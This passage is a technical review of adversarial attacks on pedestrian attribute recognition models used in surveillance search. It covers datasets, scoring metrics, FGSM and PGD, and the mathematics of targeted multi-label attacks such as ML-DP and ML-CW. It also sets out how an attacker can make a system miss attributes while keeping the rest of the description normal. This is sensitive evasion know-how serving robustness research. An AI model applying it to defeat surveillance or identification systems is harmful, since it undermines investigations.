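# Adversarial attacks on person attribute recognition in surveillance images

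## How attribute recognition models work and how they are attacked

In person attribute recognition, a computer vision model takes an image of one person and predicts a fixed list of yes/no labels, such as female, over 60, long sleeves, hat or backpack. Researchers call it pedestrian attribute recognition (PAR) because most of the images come from surveillance cameras that film people on foot. The labels let an investigator or other software search for a person by description when there is no name or usable image of the face.

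An adversarial attack on such a model makes a small change to the image, computed so that the model outputs wrong labels while a human viewer would still describe the person the same way. The model may then miss a backpack that the person is plainly carrying, or give the wrong gender. Because one model produces dozens of labels from the same image, an attack on one label can easily change others.

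### From a crop to a list of labels

*Rethinking of Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the task. The input is a crop, a rectangle that a pedestrian detector or human annotator has cut from a video frame so that one person fills it. The output is a vector $y \in \{0,1\}^M$, with one entry for each of $M$ attributes. Surveillance crops have low resolution, whereas attribute recognition on photographs found through search engines uses sharp pictures that often show several people.

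Their baseline model has the standard design. They resize each crop to 256 by 128 pixels and feed it to ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network with about 24 million parameters. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image in many layers, so its early features depend on a few neighbouring pixels and only the later ones cover larger areas. This shared encoder ends in a set of features for the whole person, and a classifier turns them into one raw score, or logit, $z_j$ for each attribute. A sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability, and a threshold converts the probability into a label:

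$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_j}}, \qquad \hat{y}_j = 1 \text{ if } p_j \ge 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of zero, so $|z_j|$, the attribute's margin, measures how far the attribute is from changing its label. Each attribute has its own sigmoid, so this last step allows a model to predict both "bald" and "long hair" for the same head. But all attributes share the encoder, so a change to the image that shifts the shared features can move many logits at once.

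Training minimises binary cross-entropy, summed over the attributes. This loss grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. Most attributes are absent from most images, so developers usually give extra weight to the images that show them. By default, Jia and colleagues weight images with attribute $j$ by $\sqrt{1/(2r_j)}$ and the rest by $\sqrt{1/(2(1-r_j))}$, where $r_j$ is the share of training images with the attribute. If 2% of the images have an attribute, the weights are 5 and about 0.7.

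### PromptPAR and the use of text

In the ResNet50 model, an attribute is only a position in the output vector, so the network receives no information that "long hair" concerns hair. In *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition via CLIP based Prompt Vision-Language Fusion*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) built PromptPAR, a model that also takes the attribute names as input. It uses CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs so that matching images and texts are close together in a shared feature space.

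PromptPAR expands each attribute into a sentence, such as "a pedestrian whose hair is long", and CLIP's text encoder turns each sentence into a feature vector. Wang and colleagues pad the narrow image crop with black pixels to make it square, then resize it to 224 by 224. CLIP's image encoder, a Transformer, cuts the square into patches and relates every patch to every other, so distant parts of the body can influence each other from the first layer. A single Transformer layer then mixes the image features with the sentence features. The classifier takes the mixed sentence features, one vector for each attribute, and ends in the same sigmoid as before.

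Wang and colleagues keep both CLIP encoders frozen and train only the classifier and a few dozen additional input vectors, called prompts. Some prompts interact only with one horizontal band of the image, such as the head or the feet. The trained parameters number 3.27 million, 0.75% of what full fine-tuning would adjust. Their visualisations show that the model uses the whole figure to recognise gender, the head region for hairstyle and the foot region for shoes.

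PromptPAR uses the same sentences for every image, so an attacker who can alter only the image has to attack through the image encoder. The frozen encoders are public, so an attacker without the trained model can still download most of its weights.

### The datasets and what the labels are for

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Richly Annotated Dataset for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, describe searching for people as the main practical use, citing the hunt for the two Boston Marathon bombing suspects as an example. They chose some of their attributes from suggestions by the UK Home Office and British police. To search, an operator asks for, say, a man with a hat and a backpack, and the system returns the crops whose labels match. One wrong label is enough to drop the right person from the results. Attributes are also supporting evidence in tracking and in re-identification, the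 task of matching the same person across cameras.

Most of the attack evidence comes from four datasets. The figures for the first three are from Jia and colleagues, and those for the last are from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*.

| Dataset | Images | Source | Attributes annotated | Attributes scored | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETA | 19,000 | ten smaller datasets | 61 yes/no, 4 multi-class | 35 | 7,600 |
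| PA100K | 100,000 | outdoor surveillance cameras | 26 | 26 | 10,000 |
| RAPv2 | 84,928 | indoor shopping mall | 72 | 54 | 16,985 |
| MSP60K | 60,122 | eight scenes, including a market, kitchens and a ski resort | 57 | 57 | 23,822 (random split) or 24,994 (cross-domain split) |

Sources disagree on how many attributes the RAPv2 annotators labelled (Jin and colleagues give 76), but experiments generally use the same 54.

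Crops vary widely in quality. In *HydraPlus-Net*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) collected PA100K from 598 camera scenes and discarded crops smaller than 50 by 100 pixels. PETA includes crops as small as 17 by 39 pixels. Jin and colleagues deliberately degraded a third of the MSP60K images with blur, noise, occlusion and lighting changes.

All four datasets are unbalanced. *Data Augmentation Imbalance For Imbalanced Attribute Classification* (2020) cites pedestrian data in which about 14% of people wear formal clothing on the lower body and 13% on the upper body. Other attributes are much rarer, and benchmarks usually drop many of the rarest before scoring. For example, *Improving Pedestrian Attribute Recognition With Weakly-Supervised Multi-Scale Attribute-Specific Localization* (2019) keeps the 35 PETA attributes found in more than 5% of images and, for the first version of RAP, the 51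 found in more than 1%. Attributes are also correlated. Jin and colleagues found that padded coats nearly always appear with long sleeves in MSP60K, while baldness rarely appears with long or black hair. A model can learn these correlations from the data even though its output layer does not enforce them.

How images are split into training and test sets matters when interpreting attack results. Jia and colleagues found that 57.7% of PETA's test images, and at least 31.5% of RAPv2's, show people who also appear in the training set, often in nearly identical frames. When they re-divided PETA so that no person appeared in both sets, their baseline's mean accuracy (defined below) fell from 84.4% to 71.6%. PA100K avoids this problem by keeping all images from one camera track in the same set. MSP60K's cross-domain split is harder still, because models train on five scenes and are tested on three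 others.

Liu and colleagues point out another weakness of PETA. Its annotators labelled one randomly chosen image of each person and copied the labels to that person's other images, so an image taken from the front may be labelled "backpack" when no backpack is visible. Some apparent model errors on PETA, with or without an attack, are therefore labelling errors.

### How researchers score the labels

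Plain accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is almost useless for rare attributes. Suppose 20 people in a set of 1,000 wear a hat. A model that always answers "no hat" is right 980 times and scores 98%, though it has never found a hat. The field therefore uses mean accuracy, or mA. For each attribute it takes the accuracy on people who have it and the accuracy on people who lack it, averages the two, and then averages over all attributes:

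$$\mathrm{mA}=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(a_j^{+}+a_j^{-}\right),\qquad a_j^{+}=\frac{TP_j}{TP_j+FN_j},\qquad a_j^{-}=\frac{TN_j}{TN_j+FP_j}$$

Here $a_j^{+}$ is the accuracy on people who have attribute $j$, and $a_j^{-}$ is the accuracy on people who lack it. $TP_j$ and $TN_j$ count the images in which the model correctly predicts that the attribute is present or absent, respectively. $FP_j$ counts false alarms, and $FN_j$ counts misses. The model that never predicts a hat gets 0% on the 20 wearers and 100% on the other 980, for an average of 50%.

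The same example shows how plain accuracy can understate the effect of an attack. A reasonable model that finds 16 of the 20 hats and raises 10 false alarms has a plain accuracy of 98.6% and an mA for hats of 89.5%. An attack that suppresses every "hat" answer lowers plain accuracy by 0.6 points, to 98.0%, but lowers mA by 39.5 points, to 50%.

An mA near 50% after an attack means that the labels are no better than random guesses about the person. Half of the labels need not have flipped; in the hat example, the attack changed 26 answers out of 1,000. A model that got every label wrong would score 0%, so a value a little below 50% means the answers are slightly worse than chance.

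Mean accuracy treats each attribute separately. Li and colleagues introduced four further measures to the field, which look at one person at a time and better reflect whether the whole description is right. With the counts now taken over the attributes of a single image,

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},\quad \mathrm{Prec}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\quad \mathrm{Rec}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\quad \mathrm{F1}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{Prec}\cdot\mathrm{Rec}}{\mathrm{Prec}+\mathrm{Rec}}.$$

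Precision is the share of reported attributes that the person really has, recall is the share of the person's attributes that the model reports, and F1 combines the two. The published score is an average over images. (Li and colleagues compute F1 from the averaged precision and recall, Jia and colleagues image by image; the difference is usually small.)

Instance accuracy, precision, recall and F1 give no credit for correctly predicting that an attribute is absent, so they are stricter than they look. Suppose a person has four of PA100K's 26 attributes, and a model predicts three of them correctly, misses the fourth and predicts one the person doesn't have. The model gets 24 of 26 labels right, or 92%, but its instance accuracy is 3/5, or 60%, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 75%.

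One kind of score can change without the other. When Jia and colleagues added the class weights described above to their PA100K baseline, mA rose by 1.76 points but F1 hardly changed, because the model found more of the rare attributes but also produced more false alarms. Attacks that mostly erase attributes will also affect recall and precision differently from attacks that mostly invent them, so a single score gives little information about how the labels changed.

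Without an attack, PromptPAR reaches an mA of 88.8% on PETA, 87.5% on PA100K and 83.1% on RAPv2. Jin and colleagues measured its mA at 78.8% on MSP60K's random split and 63.2% on the cross-domain split. An attack needs to lower mA by only 13 points to reach chance level on the cross-domain split, compared with 39 on PETA, so the raw sizes of the drops are not comparable.

### Perturbations, bounds and attackers

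Write the image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a second list $\delta$ of the same length, and the model receives $x+\delta$. To keep the change hard to notice, researchers limit its size with a norm bound, $\epsilon$. The two common kinds are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\epsilon.$$

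The L-infinity bound lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The L2 bound limits the overall Euclidean length of the change, but lets the attacker spread it across many pixels or concentrate it in a few.

A value of $\epsilon$ means something quite different under an L-infinity bound than under an L2 bound. *Adversarial Semantic and Label Perturbation Attack for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an L-infinity bound of 10/255, or ten steps on the 0-to-255 scale in which image files store colour. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if each changes by the full allowance, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 15.2 when values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 length of only 1, but that change is about 25 times the L-infinity bound. Keeping a perturbation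 within a bound also only approximates making it invisible. The paper reports that its perturbed images are hard to recognise as altered when viewed alone, but that careful comparison with the originals reveals differences.

Low resolution adds a complication specific to surveillance. The smallest crop in the PETA dataset holds 17 × 39 × 3 = 1,989 values. If the attacker adds noise after the system has enlarged the crop to 224 × 224, the attacker controls about 75 times as many values as the camera recorded, including those in the black padding. This noise is a valid test of the model, but it represents an attacker with access to the processing pipeline. A person walking past the camera could not produce it.

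Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects each logit. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, so they either send the model many queries and learn from its answers, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the target. A universal perturbation is one fixed noise pattern used for every image. The attacker computes it once and can then apply it with almost no further effort, which suits a live video stream.

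Papers do not always use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" in the same way. Kong and colleagues describe their universal attack, ASL-PAR, as black-box at test time because applying the finished noise requires no gradients. But they compute that noise from PromptPAR's gradients, so under the usual definition the attack is white-box when they test it on the same PromptPAR model. It is black-box only when they test it on a model they did not use to make the noise.

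### Two basic attacks: FGSM and PGD

Most digital attacks start from the training loss and run it in reverse. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss larger. For a model with $M$ attributes the natural choice is the summed binary cross-entropy:

$$L(x,y)=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[y_j\log p_j(x)+(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j(x))\big]$$

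The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM moves each value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the loss were linear in the image, no other perturbation within the L-infinity bound could raise it more. Under an L2 bound, the corresponding step is $\epsilon\,\nabla_x L/\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, which puts most of the change where the gradient is largest.

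Neural networks are far from linear, so the direction that was best at the start may stop being best halfway. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original image back to the limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon=10/255$ and $\alpha=2/255$, a value can reach the limit in five steps, and the remaining steps refine the pattern. The attack often starts from a random point within the bound. To push the model towards a particular set of wrong labels, the attacker replaces $y$ with those labels and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

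Both methods date from work on classifiers that choose one class per image, and the summed loss behaves less well with many labels. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{j=1}^{M}(p_j-y_j)\,\nabla_x z_j,$$

so each attribute pulls on the image in proportion to its current error. Take three attributes that the person really has. One that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 contributes with a weight of 0.01, and one at 0.60 with a weight of 0.40. An attribute that the attack has already pushed down to 0.05 contributes 0.95. The attack therefore goes on spending effort on labels that are already wrong and largely neglects those that the model is surest about. An attacker who reuses the weighted training loss adds a further tilt, towards rare attributes that happen to be present. A large rise in the loss can thus come from a few labels that are very wrong, with the rest of the description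 intact.

### How much direct evidence there is

Few experiments have tested attacks directly on surveillance images. Kong and colleagues present their 2025 work as the first on attacking and defending PAR models, and their main target is a single model, PromptPAR. Research on face and clothing attributes is partly applicable because those models also take one image and predict many yes/no labels from shared features. Wang and colleagues ran PromptPAR on LFWA, a dataset of face photographs with 40 attributes each, and reached an mA of 87.2%, close to its score on PA100K. Findings from faces about how attacks work, such as how changing one label can change another, can therefore apply to whole bodies. Success rates and the perturbation sizes needed are much less transferable because a face photograph usually shows its subject large and clear, while a surveillance crop may be only a few dozen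 pixels wide. People in surveillance footage may also be partly hidden, as Li and colleagues found for about a third of the people in their mall footage.

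## The mathematics of changing several labels at once

An attacker who wants a surveillance system to miss a backpack may also want the rest of the description to stay as it was, so that the record looks normal. Such an attack has one list of labels to change and another to preserve. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ that the model labels correctly, a set $A$ of labels to flip and a set $B$ of labels to hold, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation $r$ that does both:

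$$\min_r \|r\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y_a(x+r)\neq y_a \text{ for all } a\in A,\qquad \hat y_b(x+r)=y_b \text{ for all } b\in B.$$

The two sets cannot overlap, and $A$ must contain at least one label. Labels outside both sets may change freely. Song and colleagues also define an untargeted attack, which succeeds if any label becomes wrong. This is easy with 35 attributes, so they concentrate on the targeted version.

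### The smallest perturbation in a linear model

Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if the model predicts attribute $j$ and $-1$ if it does not. The margin is then $m_j=s_jz_j(x)$. Define $u_j=-s_j\nabla_x z_j(x)$, the direction in which a small change to the image erodes that margin fastest. For small $r$,

$$s_jz_j(x+r)\approx m_j-u_j^\top r.$$

Flipping attribute $a$ therefore requires $u_a^\top r\ge m_a$, and keeping attribute $b$ unchanged requires $u_b^\top r\le m_b$. When the attack has to flip only one label and can ignore the rest, the shortest solution points along $u$ and has length $m/\|u\|$. DeepFool, a 2016 attack on classifiers that choose one class per image, repeats steps of this kind.

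For several labels, suppose that the attacker decides exactly how far each margin should fall and collects these amounts in a vector $t$. With the directions $u_j$ as the columns of a matrix $U$, the requirement is $U^\top r=t$. An image has far more pixel values than labels, so many perturbations satisfy it. The shortest one must be a combination of the columns of $U$, because any other component would add length without moving a score. Substituting $r=U\lambda$ gives $U^\top U\lambda=t$, and hence

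$$r=U(U^\top U)^{-1}t,\qquad \|r\|^2=t^\top(U^\top U)^{-1}t.$$

This is the step in ML-DP, the multi-label version of DeepFool that Song and colleagues propose. Because a neural network is only approximately linear, ML-DP recomputes the gradients after each step, for up to 20 rounds in their tests, but it is not guaranteed to converge. It keeps the perturbation that satisfies the most constraints, choosing the smaller one if there is a tie.

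The matrix $U^\top U$ contains the inner products between the gradients, so it determines which combinations of labels can be reached with a small perturbation. If no gradient is a linear combination of the others, the linear model has a solution for every combination of labels, including those that no person could have.

ML-DP replaces every inequality with an equality, which sets $t_j=m_j$ for the held labels as well as the targeted ones. This is a weakness because the step, as printed, also pushes the held labels' scores to their thresholds, and it is the same step whichever labels the attacker wants to hold. Only the rule for choosing the best result treats the two sets differently. Setting $t_b=0$ for the held labels would keep their scores still instead.

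### An example with two attributes

Take two attributes whose gradients have length 1 and whose margins both equal $m$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between $u_1$ and $u_2$. Then

$$U^\top U=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (U^\top U)^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\rho\\ -\rho&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

To flip both attributes, set $t=(m,m)$. To flip the first while keeping the second's score exactly where it was, set $t=(m,0)$. The lengths are

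$$\|r_{\text{both}}\|=m\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}},\qquad \|r_{\text{one, score held}}\|=\frac{m}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

| Goal | $\rho=-0.8$ | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first, ignore the second | $1.00m$ | $1.00m$ | $1.00m$ |
| Flip both | $3.16m$ | $1.41m$ | $1.05m$ |
| Flip the first, hold the second's score | $1.67m$ | $1.00m$ | $1.67m$ |
| Flip the first, hold only the second's label | $1.00m$ | $1.00m$ | $1.00m$ |

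The sign of $\rho$ depends on the person as well as on the model, because $u_j$ points towards whichever label the attribute does not have now. Suppose a model has learned that padded coats go with long sleeves, so that the gradients of the two logits have a cosine of 0.8. If the person has both, removing both labels takes a perturbation of size $1.05m$. If the person has long sleeves but no padded coat, adding the coat and removing the sleeves goes against the learned association, and the perturbation must be three times as large, at $3.16m$. In this model, changes that fit the correlations in the training data need smaller perturbations than changes that go against them.

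The last row of the table shows that holding a label is much easier than holding a score. At $\rho=0.8$, flipping the first attribute lowers the second's margin from $m$ to $0.2m$, but its label survives. If the margins differ, the hold is free whenever $m_2\ge\rho m_1$. Below that point the cost is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_1^2-2\rho m_1m_2+m_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, this is $1.12m_1$ when the second margin is half as large as the first, $1.41m_1$ when it is a fifth as large, and close to $1.67m_1$ when the second attribute is already on its threshold. An attacker who freezes every score therefore often uses a larger perturbation than necessary. The same condition offers a simple explanation for the unintended flips seen in experiments on single attributes. An attack on the first attribute also flips the second if $m_2<\rho m_1$.

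Adding up perturbations made for one label at a time does not solve the joint problem. The sum $mu_1+mu_2$ lowers each margin by $m(1+\rho)$. This is more than necessary when $\rho=0.8$, but when $\rho=-0.8$ it is only $0.2m$, so neither label flips. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) similarly reports that naively combining universal noise patterns learned for individual labels did not produce successful attacks on several labels.

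For $M$ labels with equal margins and the same cosine between every pair, flipping all of them costs

$$m\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}}.$$

With orthogonal gradients, this is $m\sqrt M$, or $5.9m$ for 35 attributes. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.3, it falls to $1.8m$. *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, by Ma, Zheng and colleagues, also uses correlations between labels to make successful perturbations smaller.

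All these lengths are L2 lengths. Under an L-infinity bound, the smallest change that flips one label in the linear model is $m$ divided by the sum of the absolute gradient values. The cosine is no longer enough to determine how large a change is needed to flip two labels, because the size also depends on the pixels at which the gradients agree in sign.

### The Carlini-Wagner version

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner published an attack that replaces hard constraints with penalties and then minimises the total by gradient descent. Song and colleagues adapted it to many labels as ML-CW. They write it in terms of probabilities and a threshold of 0.5; in terms of logits, the equivalent is

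$$\min_r\ \|r\|+\lambda\Big[\sum_{a\in A}\max\big(0,\,s_az_a(x+r)\big)+\sum_{b\in B}\max\big(0,\,-s_bz_b(x+r)\big)\Big].$$

A label the attacker wants to change adds to the penalty until it flips, while a label the attacker wants to preserve adds to it only if it crosses its threshold. Labels that already have the desired values therefore contribute nothing to the gradient, whereas with summed cross-entropy they still would.

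The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the labels relative to the size of the perturbation. ML-CW searches for its value, starting at 100,000 and then multiplying by ten or halving depending on whether the attack succeeded. Song and colleagues tried ten values for each image, with up to 1,000 gradient steps per value, which takes far more computation than FGSM's single step.

Many attackers use cross-entropy for the held labels too, adding a term to the objective that favours keeping them correct. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) found that on Open Images, a dataset with 9,600 labels, the gradient for flipping the targets and the gradient for preserving the rest were often strongly opposed. The two-attribute example explains why. If flipping the first label means moving along $u_1$ and preserving the second means moving along $-u_2$,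 the cosine between these directions is $-\rho$, so they are nearly opposite when the attributes are closely aligned.

Mahmood and Elhamifar instead remove from the attack the component that would change the loss on the held labels. If $g$ is the gradient of that loss, they multiply the perturbation by

$$P=I-\frac{gg^\top}{\|g\|^2},$$

so that, to first order, the total loss on the held labels stays the same. With one held label and an L2 bound, this reproduces the $m/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ solution. With many it is looser, because one held label can become less secure while another becomes more so.

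### Tests on object photographs

Song and colleagues tested their attacks on Pascal VOC 2007 and 2012, two collections of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, such as person and sofa. They attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network that they had retrained with a separate sigmoid for each label. All attacks were white-box and used only images for which the model got every label right.

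In the "random" test, they took 1,000 images from each dataset and chose one present and one absent label in each image to flip while keeping the other 18 unchanged. In the "extreme" test, the goal was to flip all 20. Besides ML-DP and ML-CW, they ran FGSM, its L2 counterpart FGM, and Rank I and Rank II, which attack the order of the scores. The table gives the percentage of targeted labels that each attack failed to flip.

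| Attack | Flip 2, VOC 2007 | Flip 2, VOC 2012 | Flip 20, VOC 2007 | Flip 20, VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| FGM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| ML-DP | 71.5 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| ML-CW | 5.0 | 1.7 | 55.1 | 5.2 |
| Rank I | 19.0 | 20.1 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Rank II | 0.0 | 0.9 | 87.6 | 90.3 |

The one-step attacks missed about 90% of the targets even when there were only two. They disturbed fewer than 2% of the held labels, but this does not show that they were precise, because an attack that did nothing would disturb none. ML-CW missed few targets and disturbed at most 0.4% of the held labels. It also made the smallest changes in this test, with a root-mean-square size of about 2.4 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. ML-DP's changes were more than four times as large. Song and colleagues say this is because many linear constraints are hard to satisfy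 at once, but pushing the held labels to their thresholds may also contribute.

The ranking attacks suit systems that sort labels by score without a fixed threshold. Rank I tries to put every label that should be absent below every label that should be present. It can stop too early. If a photograph shows two objects, scored 0.98 and 0.99, and the attacker wants to remove the first, the order is already correct and the attack does nothing. Rank II also requires newly removed labels to rank below those that were absent all along, and newly added labels to rank above those already present. This made it the most successful attack on two labels, but its perturbations were about twice as large as ML-CW's. Person attribute models normally use a fixed threshold, which ML-CW targets directly.

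A further test on VOC 2007 changed one named label and kept the other 19 fixed, with 100 images for each label. ML-CW failed to remove "person" from 7% of the images and failed to add "sheep" to 8%. Rank II never failed to remove "person" but failed to add "sheep" 15% of the time. ML-CW left most of the altered predictions close to 0.5, where they are easy to reverse, because its penalty drops to zero once a label crosses the threshold. Saving the altered images as JPEGs moved the predictions considerably closer to their original values, though less reliably for large perturbations.

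The results for flipping all 20 labels conflict. ML-CW missed 55% of them on VOC 2007 and 5% on VOC 2012, although the model type, the labels, the accuracy without an attack and the size of the perturbations were all similar. Song and colleagues offer no explanation. On VOC 2012, where the attack mostly worked, flipping 20 labels took a perturbation 4.2 times as large as flipping two did. The linear model with orthogonal gradients and equal margins predicts a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

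The discrepancy seems to depend on the particular trained model and attack, judging by a later study. In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Song's model and tried to make it report all 20 objects at once. This goal is slightly different, since labels already present stay on and an image counts as a success only if every label is on. ML-CW succeeded on 45% of images from VOC 2007 and 42% from VOC 2012, so the gap nearly disappeared. But an iterative attack with momentum succeeded on 1.4% and 97.3%, respectively. Against ML-GCN, a model that explicitly learns relations between labels, both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images from each dataset.

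Liu and colleagues confirmed that one-step attacks are weak. On the two VOC datasets, FGSM and FGM produced five or more labels on fewer than 1% of images, even though FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD, with 40 small steps, did so on 86% to 100% of images. Flipping every label seems hardest when the attacker lacks gradients. *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks* (2025) found black-box attacks effective for several kinds of goal but not for this extreme one.

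The algebra applies to any attribute model with usable gradients, but the percentages come from a few networks and from ordinary photographs.

### Correlation helps accuracy and spreads attacks

*Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021) studies an attacker who wants to flip as many labels as possible, regardless of which ones. It uses "transferability" to mean the spread of one perturbation's effect from label to label, not from model to model. Its main result is an upper bound on the adversarial risk $R(\epsilon)$, the expected loss on new images when an attacker makes the most damaging change of L2 length at most $\epsilon$ to each image.

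They prove it for a linear classifier with one weight vector $w_j$ per label, using the hinge loss, which is positive whenever a label is wrong or its margin is below 1. The losses of all the labels are added together. If $n$ is the number of training examples and $\hat R(\epsilon)$ is the corresponding risk on the training data, then

$$R(\epsilon)\le \hat R(\epsilon)+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\mathrm{CMI}\cdot\mathbb E_z\Big[\sup_W\big(\ell(W,z)+\epsilon\,C_{W,z}\big)^2\Big]},$$

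$$\hat R(\epsilon)\le\hat R(0)+\epsilon\,\mathbb E\Big[\sup_W \tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_{i} C_{W,z_i}\Big],\qquad C_{W,z}=\max_{b\in\{0,1\}^M}\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^M b_js_jw_j\Big\|_2.$$

Here $z$ is an image with its true labels, $\ell$ is the loss without an attack, and the supremum runs over all weights $W$ that training could produce. CMI, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the classifier depends on the particular examples in its training set. A classifier that depends on them heavily is more likely to do worse on new data.

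The quantity $C$ describes the attack. For each label, $-s_jw_j$ is the direction that erodes its margin, so $C$ is the greatest length obtainable by adding up the directions of some subset of labels. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can raise the total loss by at most $\epsilon C$. With two labels and unit weights,

$$C=\max\big(1,\sqrt{2+2\rho}\big),$$

which is 1.41 for orthogonal directions and 1.90 at $\rho=0.8$. It reaches its maximum when all the directions coincide.

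Label correlation enters the bound twice, with opposite effects. If two attributes usually occur together and the model learns this, their weight vectors become aligned. Yang and colleagues argue that this alignment leaves less uncertainty about the classifier as a whole, which lowers CMI and improves accuracy on clean images. But alignment also raises $C$, so one perturbation can change both predicted labels.

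The researchers examined the trade-off by training linear classifiers on Creepware, a cybersecurity dataset with 966 examples and 16 labels, with a penalty derived from their analysis. As they strengthened the penalty, the average absolute cosine between the labels' weight vectors fell from 0.23 to 0.12. Micro-F1, which pools the counts for all labels, fell from 0.76 to 0.70 on clean data but rose from 0.34 to 0.53 under attack. The penalty also discourages large gradients and small margins, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of alignment.

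The bound is an upper limit on risk, so a higher bound does not prove that the risk is higher. The proof covers only linear models, although Yang and colleagues say that the conclusion extends to neural networks. It also assumes that the attacker will accept any wrong labels. Alignment hinders an attacker who wants a combination that goes against the learned correlation, which is why that attack needs a perturbation of $3.16m$ in the two-attribute example.

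### Do more labels make a model harder to attack?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They consider a model that performs $M$ tasks with a shared encoder, and they define its vulnerability as the largest change in the average loss that a small perturbation can cause. To first order, this is proportional to the length of the average of the tasks' gradients. If the gradients $g_i$ have zero mean, equal variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation, the cross terms vanish and

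$$\mathbb E\Big\|\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M g_i\Big\|_2^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^M\mathbb E\|g_i\|_2^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

Vulnerability then falls as $1/\sqrt M$, because the gradients partly cancel. Correlation weakens the effect. If every pair of gradients has correlation $\kappa$, their general formula becomes

$$\text{vulnerability}\ \propto\ \sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\kappa}{M}}.$$

For 35 tasks, this is 0.17 of the single-task value at $\kappa=0$ but 0.57 at $\kappa=0.3$, where adding more tasks cannot bring it below 0.55. Person attributes are strongly correlated, so the $\kappa=0$ case describes them poorly.

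Mao et al. and Yang et al. thus agree that correlation helps the attacker. Much of the apparent conflict arises because one paper averages and the other adds. In the two-attribute example with orthogonal gradients, the sum has length 1.41 and the average 0.71. Going from one label to two therefore raises the total damage a perturbation can do but lowers the damage per label. Neither figure shows that a particular label has become safer.

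The formula covers attacks on all tasks together, but Mao and colleagues also tested attacks on one task. They used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, and trained 110 models on pairs of tasks such as depth estimation, edge detection and segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. They then attacked the main task in each pair with 50 steps of PGD under an L-infinity bound of 4/255. Under attack, 90 of the 110 models did better than a model trained on the main task alone, and the average relative improvement over all 110 was about 10%. When they added tasks one by one, the joint gradient generally shrank, except when they added depth estimation. They attributed this exception to the large range of depth values, which produces large losses and gradients.

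*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning: Promises and Illusions* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021; published at AAAI in 2022) re-examined the earlier result with 935 models trained on combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. It confirmed the result for attacks with an L2 bound. With an L-infinity bound of 8/255, however, extra tasks no longer protected models reliably, and the same was true in general for bounds above 4/255. Models with larger encoders did even worse. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models built on ResNet50 and ResNet152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

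Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than their number. For equally weighted tasks, they bound the increase in vulnerability from adding task $N+1$ by

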